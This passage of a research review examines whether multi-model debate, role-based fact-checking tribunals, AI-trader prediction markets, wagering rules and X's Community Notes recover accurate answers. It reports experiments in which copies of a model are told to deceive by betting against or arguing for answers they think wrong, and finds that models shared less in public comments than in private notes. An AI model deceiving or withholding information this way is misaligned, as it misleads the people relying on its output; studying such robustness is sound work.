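| Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Committees that mixed models from different companies had more disagreement, but their members changed position hardly more often. Across all the committees, including those with three members, models still held their original answer at their last turn in 92% to 97% of cases.

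Qian then secretly instructed one member of each mixed committee to oppose the other's conclusion. The other member's replies leaned towards disagreement 76% of the time, up from 26%, but it changed its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases instead of 6.4%. This comparison is the best estimate of the effect of opposition itself, because Qian didn't measure how often models change their answers when asked again without discussion.

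The models may have had little reason to change their answers. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with most of what they read. Batra and colleagues found much more convergence, partly because their twelve-round figures cover questions on which the copies disagreed at first. Their models were also smaller. Keeping the same answer to an opinion question isn't an error, but a heated exchange between two chatbots is poor evidence that either has reconsidered.

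### Dividing a fact-check among several roles

Some fact-checking systems give models different jobs instead of letting them discuss as equals. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested one such system, which they call a Tribunal, in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Two models propose quotations that support or refute a claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing what it was meant to show. The program derives a verdict from the auditor's findings, or gives none.

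Every method received the same evidence for 300 claims and could not search for more. The correct verdict for each claim was "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model (Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger model (Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters) | 156 |
| The small model asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
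| Tribunal of small models | 164 |
| Tribunal of larger models | 156 |
| One small model, overruled whenever the small Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal of small models did about as well as a single larger model, but both did worse than a single small model. Using the Tribunal to overrule the small model helped, but no more than asking the small model five times, which cost about the same.

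The larger model did badly because it often answered "not enough information". One claim was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the prison sentences but didn't include the men's names, so the larger model gave that answer, while the small one accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. But when the larger model did decide, it was wrong 28 times, compared with 50 for the small one. A newsroom that worries most about publishing a false verdict might prefer the larger model.

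Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from another company to make the Tribunal more independent, so they replaced the larger Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B. On claims that the larger Qwen model had got wrong by itself, 32 of the Tribunal's 59 verdicts were wrong with the Gemma auditor, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor.

The auditor largely determines the Tribunal's verdict, and Gemma made much the same mistakes as the larger Qwen model. Of the 124 claims that both got wrong when judging alone, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. Both tended to give no verdict, as they did on the bacon claim. The small Qwen model was less similar to the larger one. When it audited the larger model's proposals and that Tribunal could overrule the larger model, the score rose by 10 percentage points, but only to 186, which the small model scored by itself.

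Roles can't make up for missing evidence either. When the researchers removed the relevant passages and left only those about other claims, the Tribunal of small models still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. It rejected "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, and the proposers and the auditor all agreed that it refuted the claim.

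### Models that play Democrats and Republicans

Political roles raise a similar problem, because a role gives a model a position to defend but no new facts. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) assigned three models the roles of a Democrat, a Republican and an American with no party. The models discussed abortion, climate change, gun control and illegal immigration for ten rounds, and another model rated their positions.

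The models playing Republicans usually moved towards the Democratic and neutral models, while the neutral ones stayed closer to the Democrats. The neutral models didn't favour the partisan that ran on the same underlying model, so the assigned role mattered more than sharing a model.

A model playing a Republican can drift away from its role without any Democrat to persuade it, so drift in a debate does not show that the Democrats won the arguments. When two models playing Republicans talked only to each other, one of them typically abandoned its role and took a contrary position. Announcing the final round also moved the Republicans towards Democratic positions in their closing statements. Both results suggest that a model expresses more of its own leaning, which audits usually place left of centre, when it keeps less closely to its role.

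The neutral role should show that leaning most clearly, because it names no party. But the researchers' instructions for writing the role's biography listed NPR and the *Financial Times* among its trusted news sources, which may have influenced its answers. The model that rated the positions may also have had its own leaning.

Two models given the same party role rarely became more extreme when they talked alone, but on some topics they did when a neutral model joined them. When two models playing Democrats discussed gun control, the neutral model also moved toward their position. A chatbot that stages a discussion between a Democrat and a Republican may therefore mislead users about which side has the better case.

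### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion tends to preserve the majority's initial view. On logic puzzles, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, GPT-5 mini corrected itself 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34%, but a smaller Gemini model did so only 3.6% of the time.

Information that only some members have can change this. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups in which some models had received false information. When one model was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than a comparable vote. On ethical questions it was worse, because the misinformed model persuaded models that would otherwise have outvoted it. When most of the group was misinformed, two of the three models tested did better with discussion.

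True information also spread more easily than false information. On one task, a single correctly informed model gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit that three such models gave, while a single misinformed model did 25% to 28% of the harm that three did. The difference was smaller on another task.

Models have less to learn from one another when they all have the same evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 judge whether a text supported a claim, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Their second-round arguments typically added little to the first round, and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

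Voting is therefore better when most models are probably right and none has information the others lack. Discussion is worth trying when one model may have evidence, such as a certified count, that the others could check but that might not affect a vote.

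## Do prediction markets find the truth, and do they still when models trade?

Prediction markets forecast elections well when traders bet a lot of money on them, though their prices on political questions are usually too close to 50%. When AI models trade, a market can combine evidence that different models have. It adds little when the traders are copies of one model with the same information.

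In the previous section, discussion was most useful when one model had evidence the others lacked. A market also suits this situation, because a trader with that evidence can profit from it without persuading anyone or revealing it.

### How a trader profits by correcting a price

On most exchanges people buy contracts from one another, so every trader needs someone to take the other side. Experiments with AI traders often use a formula instead, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which always sets a price at which traders can buy or sell.

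Take a question with two outcomes, and let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of shares that traders have bought in each. A share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. The rule keeps a running total,

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of the first outcome is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The constant b determines how many shares it takes to move the price. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) sets b to 100 for a market of AI agents.

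Suppose the price is 0.50 and a trader has good evidence that the chance is 0.62. To move the price to 0.62, the trader has to buy 100 × ln(0.62/0.38), or about 49 shares. They cost 100 × ln(0.50/0.38), or about $27.44, which averages 56 cents a share because the price rises as the trader buys. If 0.62 is right, the shares will pay out about $30.35 on average, for an expected profit of about $2.91.

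| Price after the trade | Shares bought | Cost | Expected profit if the true chance is 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 24.1 | $12.80 | $2.20 |
| 0.62 | 49.0 | $27.40 | $2.90 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.10 | $1.40 |

The trader does best by buying until the price reaches 0.62, because every share after that costs more than the 62 cents it pays on average. So a trader who makes a single trade and cares only about the average result profits most by moving the price to their honest estimate.

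By the same arithmetic, a manipulator who pushed the price from 0.62 to 0.80 to make a candidate look strong would expect to lose about $8.60. The next trader who knew better could expect to earn that amount by pushing the price back.

The informed trader has a 38% chance of losing the whole $27.40, so a cautious or poor trader will buy less and leave the price partly uncorrected. Profits are also proportional to b. If b were 10, the same correction would earn 29 cents on average, too little to pay for an hour of studying election returns. Whoever runs the market funds these profits and can lose up to b × ln 2 when the price starts at 0.50, or about $69 when b is 100.

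### Election markets against the polls

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US elections from several betting markets and from statistical models based mainly on polls, over the last month of the campaign. The two largest exchanges in the comparison were Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange that supplied trading data for the study. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

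| Forecaster | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The exchanges clearly beat the poll-based models on the presidency, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. All thirty daily scores for the national race concern one outcome, Donald Trump's victory. The poll-based models put his chance at 50% to 51% on average, while Kalshi and Polymarket put it at 57% to 60%. A forecaster who said 60% every day without looking at any evidence would have scored 0.16 and beaten them all. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so the state scores largely repeat the same test.

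The exchanges were only slightly better than FiveThirtyEight in the Senate races, which had more varied results, and worse in the House districts. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts, and its score of 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

Crane and Strumpf also calculated the returns for a trader who trusted FiveThirtyEight and each day bought one Kalshi contract per contest, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced. This trader would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the national race and gained 58 cents per dollar in the House districts.

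The amount of money traded may explain the difference. Traders spent $168 million on Kalshi's two main presidential contracts and $10 million on its Senate contracts, but $236,000 on all 24 House districts combined, which Kalshi listed six days before the election. With so little at stake, few people had a reason to research any one district. Crane and Strumpf favour this explanation but acknowledge that the House sample is too small to rule out chance.

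Agreement among the exchanges is not independent confirmation, because anyone can see Polymarket's price and trade on Kalshi when the two differ. The exchanges' errors therefore tend to match, as do the errors of models trained on the same text.

The longer record is more encouraging. Crane and Strumpf cite earlier work by Paul Rhode and Strumpf on New York's election betting, which ran openly from the 1880s. The betting favourite won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940, and for most of that period there were no scientific polls.

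### How to read a political price

A market can favour the right candidates and still give misleading probabilities. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked the calibration of 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts using 353 million trades. For each type of contract, Le fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + s × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and P is how often the event happened. Perfect calibration means that a is 0 and s is 1. If s is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply.

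For political contracts on Kalshi, s was 1.83 between two days and a week before the outcome. If a is close to zero, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%, and 30 cents to about 17%. Polymarket's political prices showed the same tendency, with an average s of 1.45. For sports contracts on Kalshi, s was much closer to 1 over the same period.

Politics was the worst calibrated of the six subjects Le studied on Kalshi. Political prices missed the actual frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points or less for every other subject. But political contracts had the best Brier score, 0.119, while the others scored between 0.156 and 0.185. Political prices were better than the others at separating events that happened from events that didn't, even though they were too close to 50%.

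That makes the error fairly harmless for someone who only wants to know which outcome is more likely. It matters more to a newspaper that reports a 70-cent price as a 70% chance. A simple correction would push political prices away from 50%, but how far depends on the exchange, the type of contract and how long remains until the outcome. Many of the contracts concerned the same few elections. When Le allowed for this, the overall pattern remained, but the estimates were much less precise than one would expect from millions of trades.

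Le suggests that determined partisans on both sides may hold prices in political markets near the middle. The data can't confirm this, because they show trades but not who made them.

### Why a few unbiased traders can be enough

Kalshi's records for 2024 show which trades came from the same person, but not that person's name or vote. The traders differed sharply from the electorate, since 86% were men and half were under 30. Crane and Strumpf grouped them by how often they traded.

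| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Money on Trump in the main presidential contracts | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −56% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −10% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −10% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −2% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

The researchers estimated each trader's partisanship from the 2024 vote in their postal area. Among people who made ten trades or fewer, Republicans put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican outcomes than Democrats did. Among those who made more than 100, the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each trader by the amount of money they traded.

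Economists call the idea behind this the marginal-trader hypothesis. Most participants may be biased, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. In the simple model that Crane and Strumpf use, the price is a weighted average of what traders believe,

p = Σλᵢqᵢ / Σλᵢ

where qᵢ is trader i's estimate of the probability and λᵢ is proportional to the money that trader commits. Suppose 900 casual traders put a candidate's chance at 0.50 and stake $20 each, while ten well-informed traders put it at 0.62 and stake $20,000 each. The price is 0.61, although the informed traders are only about 1% of the crowd. If the exchange allows nobody to stake more than $850, the price falls to 0.54.

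PredictIt, a smaller exchange, limits positions to $850 per contract. Its traders followed their party more closely in 2016, when registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%. In 2024 its Brier score for the national race was 0.219, between those of the large exchanges and the poll-based models. Both results fit the hypothesis, although the party comparison includes only 239 people.

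The Kalshi averages obscure differences among heavy traders. Most of the heavy traders' money came from people who held positions on both sides of a contract, as traders do when they want to profit from price movements regardless of who wins. These people show no partisan lean almost by definition. Heavy traders who mainly backed one side still had a partisan gap of 4.8 points. They also made money, but they had mostly backed Trump, and one election isn't enough to tell whether their profits came from skill.

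Le found that on Kalshi, prices in political trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than those in single-contract trades (s was 1.74 compared with 1.19). If large trades corrected prices, the reverse should be true. The two studies' findings are compatible if many large trades come from wealthy people who trade rarely, but neither study tests this. On Polymarket, the effect of trade size was not reliable.

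*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) summarises a study by Bossaerts and colleagues that also supports the importance of a small informed group. Among markets that used the logarithmic scoring rule, those with a small minority of informed traders forecast better than those with none.

Manipulation is harder to assess. In 2024, one trader used several accounts to build a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that this was manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive became known. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's, but Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap the position explains.

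In a field experiment that Galanis also describes, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. The formula guarantees a reward for correcting a distorted price, but traders will only correct it if they notice the distortion and think the reward is worth collecting.

### Can AI traders combine what each of them knows?

Galanis tested this with three AI traders at a time. Each market asked whether a company's profits would pass a target, and the answer depended on three yes-or-no facts. Each trader privately knew only some of the facts, but together they knew enough to settle the question. The traders took turns trading under the logarithmic scoring rule and could see every earlier trade.

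In the easiest version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three facts are yes. Here, all three are. The first trader knows that one fact is yes, which makes the chance of a yes answer 75%, and so buys until the price is 0.75. The second trader infers from that price that the first trader's fact is yes. The second trader's own fact is also yes, so the answer must be yes, and the price goes to 1.

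The hardest version adapts a well-known logic puzzle. The answer is yes only if exactly two of three facts, A, B and C, are yes. All three are yes, so the right answer is no. The first trader knows B and C, the second A and C, and the third A and B.

The first trader sees two yeses, can't tell whether A makes a third, and sets the price at 0.50. The others can infer that B and C aren't both no, because if they were, the first trader would have set the price at 0. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.50. But if C had been no, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. So the third trader can infer from the unchanged price that C is yes, and should set the price to 0.

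| Version | Prices if every trader reasons perfectly | Median final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

An economic theorem predicts that rational traders would find the right answer in all four versions. Across 1,772 markets in January 2026, the models, which included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, reliably found it in only the first two. More than 19% of the very hard markets ended with almost complete confidence in the wrong answer, which the medians don't show.

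More capable teams had fewer such disasters. But trading for longer, allowing public comments, instructing the models to plan ahead and telling them what had worked in earlier markets made no detectable difference. When Galanis allowed comments, the models typically wrote much less in public than in their private notes, so being able to comment didn't mean they shared everything they knew.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the older ones in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, their prices more often finished near 0.50, whereas the older models' prices had finished close to the wrong answer. That is an improvement for anyone who relies on the price, because a price of 0.50 at least doesn't mislead them.

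People aren't ideal traders either. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Other experiments suggest that most people reason at most two steps about what others know, which is roughly the depth at which the models began to fail.

### A market of copies

The traders in Galanis's markets could learn from one another, even when they were copies of the same model, because each knew different facts. Begin and colleagues instead built markets from ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and gave every copy the same questions and no private evidence.

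The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one right answer and one wrong one. Each copy started with $100 and bet whenever its stated confidence in its preferred answer was higher than that answer's price. It kept its winnings for later questions, so successful traders gained influence.

The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. This gap doesn't show that trading did harm, because the paper gives the same 67.6% for a market that included one deliberately misleading agent, and two other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%. But the market didn't help, and neither did adding traders. Markets with 5 to 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

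The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters under the effective-number formula. The correlation was 0.40 for models from different families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), so ten of those are equivalent to about 2.2. Independent training therefore helped, but less than you might expect from the number of developers. Begin and colleagues didn't report whether a market that mixed these families was more accurate.

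They blame preference training for much of the correlation. To test this, they compared versions of the same model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). The clearest results come from Tulu 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes each training stage.

| Model | Error correlation before and after DPO | Accuracy before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
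| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |

This is good evidence that preference training makes a model repeat itself, but each comparison involves copies of one model, so it isn't evidence that the training makes different companies' models more alike. A model that settles on a single answer to each question will make the same mistakes every time. The larger Tulu model also became much more accurate, so a user with one copy was better off after the training, even though combining answers from many copies helped less.

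Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also made them less alike, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. More random sampling also lowered the correlation, but too much reduced accuracy.

### When most of the traders mislead

Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to work out the truth and then bet against it. For comparison, they ran discussions in which the misleading copies argued for the answer they thought was wrong.

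| Honest and misleading agents | Market accuracy | Discussion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market worked better than discussion when fewer than half of the agents were honest, and discussion worked better otherwise. One likely reason is that traders who keep betting against the truth lose money and can then move the price less, whereas a misleading speaker can keep talking. Under the scoring rule, buying an answer also raises its price, which makes further purchases more expensive.

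Still, the market's 59.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The market's advantage over discussion also depends on settling each question before the next one, because dishonest traders lose their money when questions are settled. Models discussing unsettled political claims would have no record of who had been wrong.

### Asking models to bet on their own advantage

In a market, a model's influence depends partly on how much money it happens to have. Ideally it would depend on how much the model knows about the question at hand. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a payment rule for this purpose. Each model reports a probability and a wager, and the combined forecast gives each probability a weight in proportion to its wager. Once the outcome is known, a model receives

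w × (s − r − cw)

where w is its wager and s is the score of its forecast. The benchmark r is a score based only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a constant that makes large wagers costly. The score comes from a rule such as Brier's, so a model does best by reporting the probability it believes. It can't gain by misreporting to influence r, because its own forecast doesn't enter into r.

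If a model estimates that it will outscore the others by A, its best wager is A/(2c). For example, if c is 0.5 and the model estimates a score of 0.8 for itself and 0.6 for the others, its best wager is 0.2, with an expected gain of 0.02. If it exaggerates its advantage and wagers 0.4, the expected gain falls to zero. A model that estimates it will score lower than the others should wager nothing, which removes it from the combined forecast.

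In one experiment, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research findings. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the summary of the relevant study. Averaging the four forecasts equally gave an accuracy of 71.7%. When the copies wagered instead, accuracy was 87.0%, close to the 87.6% the model achieved when it always had the summary. With eight copies, accuracy fell to 67.2% under equal averaging but stayed at 87.1% under wagering.

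From earlier payments, the copies had learned to bet heavily when they received the summary. A central system that could inspect every model's internal activity did slightly better with four copies, at 87.8%, but competing companies are unlikely to allow that access.

Differences between models improved accuracy less than differences in evidence did. When four separately developed models answered medical exam questions without extra documents, wagering scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 76.5% for equal averaging. On a broader knowledge test, wagering did no better than the best single model.

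Under this rule, the operator may have to pay out more than it collects, but Luo and colleagues prove that its loss has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of models. With scores between 0 and 1 and c at 0.5, the operator loses at most 0.5 per question. Overconfident models also wager too much until they learn from their losses, so the system needs many questions with known answers before its weights are informative.

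### How good are models at forecasting?

The best AI forecasters now roughly match professional human ones. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where participants give probabilities instead of trading, compared teams of ten on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the platform's open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

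Models do far worse if they have to rely on memory. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without letting them search for anything. On questions settled after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones. The study didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so it can't show whether they would have made money there.

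The researchers estimate that three of the four Claude models had training data that ran beyond June 2025, so some of these supposedly new events may have been in it. If they were, the models' small advantage is less impressive.

The average correlation between the models' squared errors also rose, from 0.42 on questions settled before 2025 to 0.62 on those settled after June 2025. Part of this rise may come from caution, since two models that answer 30% to everything make identical errors however they were trained. Four of the six models also came from one company. Even so, the rise is a warning about markets filled with models that can't look anything up, because they may all make the same vague guess when something new happens.

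### Bets need questions that get settled

Every payment in these systems depends on an outcome that somebody can check. As the first section noted, a certified count can settle how much the Democrats gained but not whether the suspicion of fraud is correct. A contract on fraud can't pay out until somebody decides what counts as fraud and who will rule on it.

An operator could appoint a panel, or another AI model, to give the ruling. Traders would profit by predicting that ruling. If they expected the panel to favour one party, they would earn more by matching its bias than by being right, and the price would reflect the panel's likely ruling. A debate before a partisan judge has the same weakness.

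Slow settlement is a smaller problem, because a price is available as soon as trading starts. California's 13th House district had no declared winner until December 3, 2024, four weeks after the election, but a market could have provided a forecast in the meantime. The delay does affect traders, who must either leave their money in the contract until the result is known or sell early at whatever price others will pay.

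The need for settlement also limits what the accuracy figures cover. Li and colleagues chose Polymarket questions partly because financial settlement filters out ambiguous ones, and the studies of election markets cover contests that end with an official winner. None of these studies tests how well a market would judge a politician's motives or the cause of a rise in crime.

Some disputes contain a narrower question that can be settled. A market could price whether a recount will change a state's total by more than 1%, or whether a court will order a new vote, even though it couldn't price the general claim that an election was stolen. A low price would give undecided people a reason to doubt the fraud story, especially if those who believed it had been free to bet the other way. It would be less persuasive to someone who thinks the officials running the recount are part of the fraud.

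## Does requiring agreement across political sides select accurate notes?

Unlike a market on a disputed claim, Community Notes, X's correction system, doesn't need anyone to rule on what happened. It displays a note under a post once enough people who usually disagree have rated the note helpful. The displayed notes are mostly accurate, at least on the subject that doctors have checked. But the rule also blocks accurate notes, especially about elections, and a typical note appears after most of the sharing of the post is over.

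### From proposal to display

X accepts volunteers who have been active on the site for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have followed its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). At first they can only rate other people's notes. They earn permission to write notes by rating at least five the same way the system eventually does, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026).

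A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, nearly always with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Ordinary users can't see the note at this stage. The algorithm ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes.

A note that passes waits at least another 30 minutes while more ratings come in. According to X's documentation from March 2025, X extends the wait by up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its helpful status. Once a note is displayed, new ratings can remove or restore it until two weeks after the contributor wrote it, when its status becomes final.

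### How the score separates helpfulness from politics

The algorithm tries to predict how each contributor will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

The overall mean is a baseline shared by all ratings, and leniency is high for people who rate almost everything helpful. Each rater and each note also has a position on a single line. The product of a rater's position and a note's position is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm fits all these values to reproduce the ratings so far as closely as possible. A note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after accounting for lenient raters and shared politics, and the 2022 version required it to reach 0.40.

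X's algorithm places people who approve of the same notes on the same side of a line, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. In the United States, that line is largely political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

Suppose two notes each receive 50 ratings, 84% of them helpful. The overall mean is 0.2, every rater's leniency is 0, and a rater's position is +1 if they are on the left and −1 if they are on the right.

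| | One-sided note | Two-sided note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 42 of 42 | 21 of 25 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 8 | 21 of 25 |
| Note position | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the best prediction is 1 for everyone on the left and 0 for everyone on the right. So 0.2 + helpfulness + position = 1 and 0.2 + helpfulness − position = 0, which gives a helpfulness of 0.30 and a position of 0.50. Both sides give the two-sided note an average rating of 0.84, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.84 − 0.2 = 0.64. A thousand more approving raters on the left wouldn't raise the one-sided note's helpfulness score above 0.30, because the note's political position would account for their approval.

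However, a note doesn't need equal support from both sides. With these numbers, when both sides have the same number of raters and everyone on the left approves, the note passes if a fifth of those on the right also approve.

A note also needs enough ratings. The algorithm penalises high helpfulness scores five times as heavily as it penalises extreme positions. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. It lowers the two-sided note's score from 0.64 to 0.54. With only ten ratings in the same proportions, the note would score 0.34, and it would need about 15 ratings to qualify. For a note with 50 ratings, the penalty also raises the support needed from the right from the previous paragraph's fifth to about a third.

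A helpful rating can count against a note. If the model already predicts a rating above 0.6 from someone because that person is lenient or leans the same way as the note, their helpful rating adds less than 0.40 and can pull a note that has barely reached the threshold back below it.

The 0.40 threshold still applies in the current version that Laprevotte describes. A note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. In late 2025 X added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

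### What changed when X dropped majority voting

Until the end of February 2022, X displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, so both notes in the example would have been displayed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from the eight months before this rule changed and the seven months after.

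After the change, the estimated positions of raters and notes fell less clearly into two clusters. The researchers also used data on who approved of whose notes to calculate an alignment score, which is higher when contributors divide more neatly into two opposing camps. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Although contributors divided less neatly, the hostile share of relations between them rose from 32% to 39%.

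Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rule for newcomers may explain the extra negativity. To earn permission to write notes, newcomers have to give ratings that match the system's verdicts. They can quickly justify a "not helpful" rating by spotting one obvious flaw, whereas a "helpful" rating requires checking that the sources support the note.

Other changes on the platform could also have produced these results. For instance, the number of people submitting ratings doubled between the two periods, though the pattern was similar among contributors active in both.

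The researchers asked ten outside evaluators to judge the quality of each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The researchers drew the notes at random, whether or not the algorithm had rated them helpful, so the test measures whether contributors were writing better notes. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the bridging algorithm picks better notes than a majority vote does.

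### Accuracy and delay

The clearest evidence on accuracy is a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited poor ones, such as blogs and tabloids.

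That is an impressive record on a contentious subject, but CIDRAP reports no comparison with notes that failed to win agreement. If nearly all proposed vaccine notes were accurate, the algorithm did little to raise the accuracy of those it selected. Vaccine claims are also easier to check against published research than many political claims.

Displayed notes reduce sharing, but they often arrive late. Laprevotte cites studies in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 45% to 62%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025, half of the notes that qualified for display did so more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post was published. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours.

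If reposting keeps halving every six hours, about 83% of a post's reposts have already happened by the time the typical note appears. If the note then prevents 45% to 62% of the rest, it prevents only 8% to 11% of the total. This agrees with another finding cited by Laprevotte, that the gradual introduction of Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

Notes may also lead users to delete their posts. By March 2025, users had deleted 33.4% of the posts whose notes had qualified for display, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes hadn't. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, since a note is more likely to win broad agreement when the post is plainly wrong.

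### Too few ratings or too much disagreement

X displays about 9% of all proposed notes. Meta, which adapted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, displays about 6%. Contributors can also write notes arguing that a post needs no correction, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only notes that call a post misleading. Of these, 12.0% qualified for display, 2.8% were judged unhelpful, and 85.2% remained undecided.

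Some of these notes have too few ratings. Laprevotte identified 529,847 unresolved notes that met the main model's other conditions and fell short only on helpfulness. About a third had enough support to pass if further ratings resembled the existing ones. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from qualified contributors after their first day.

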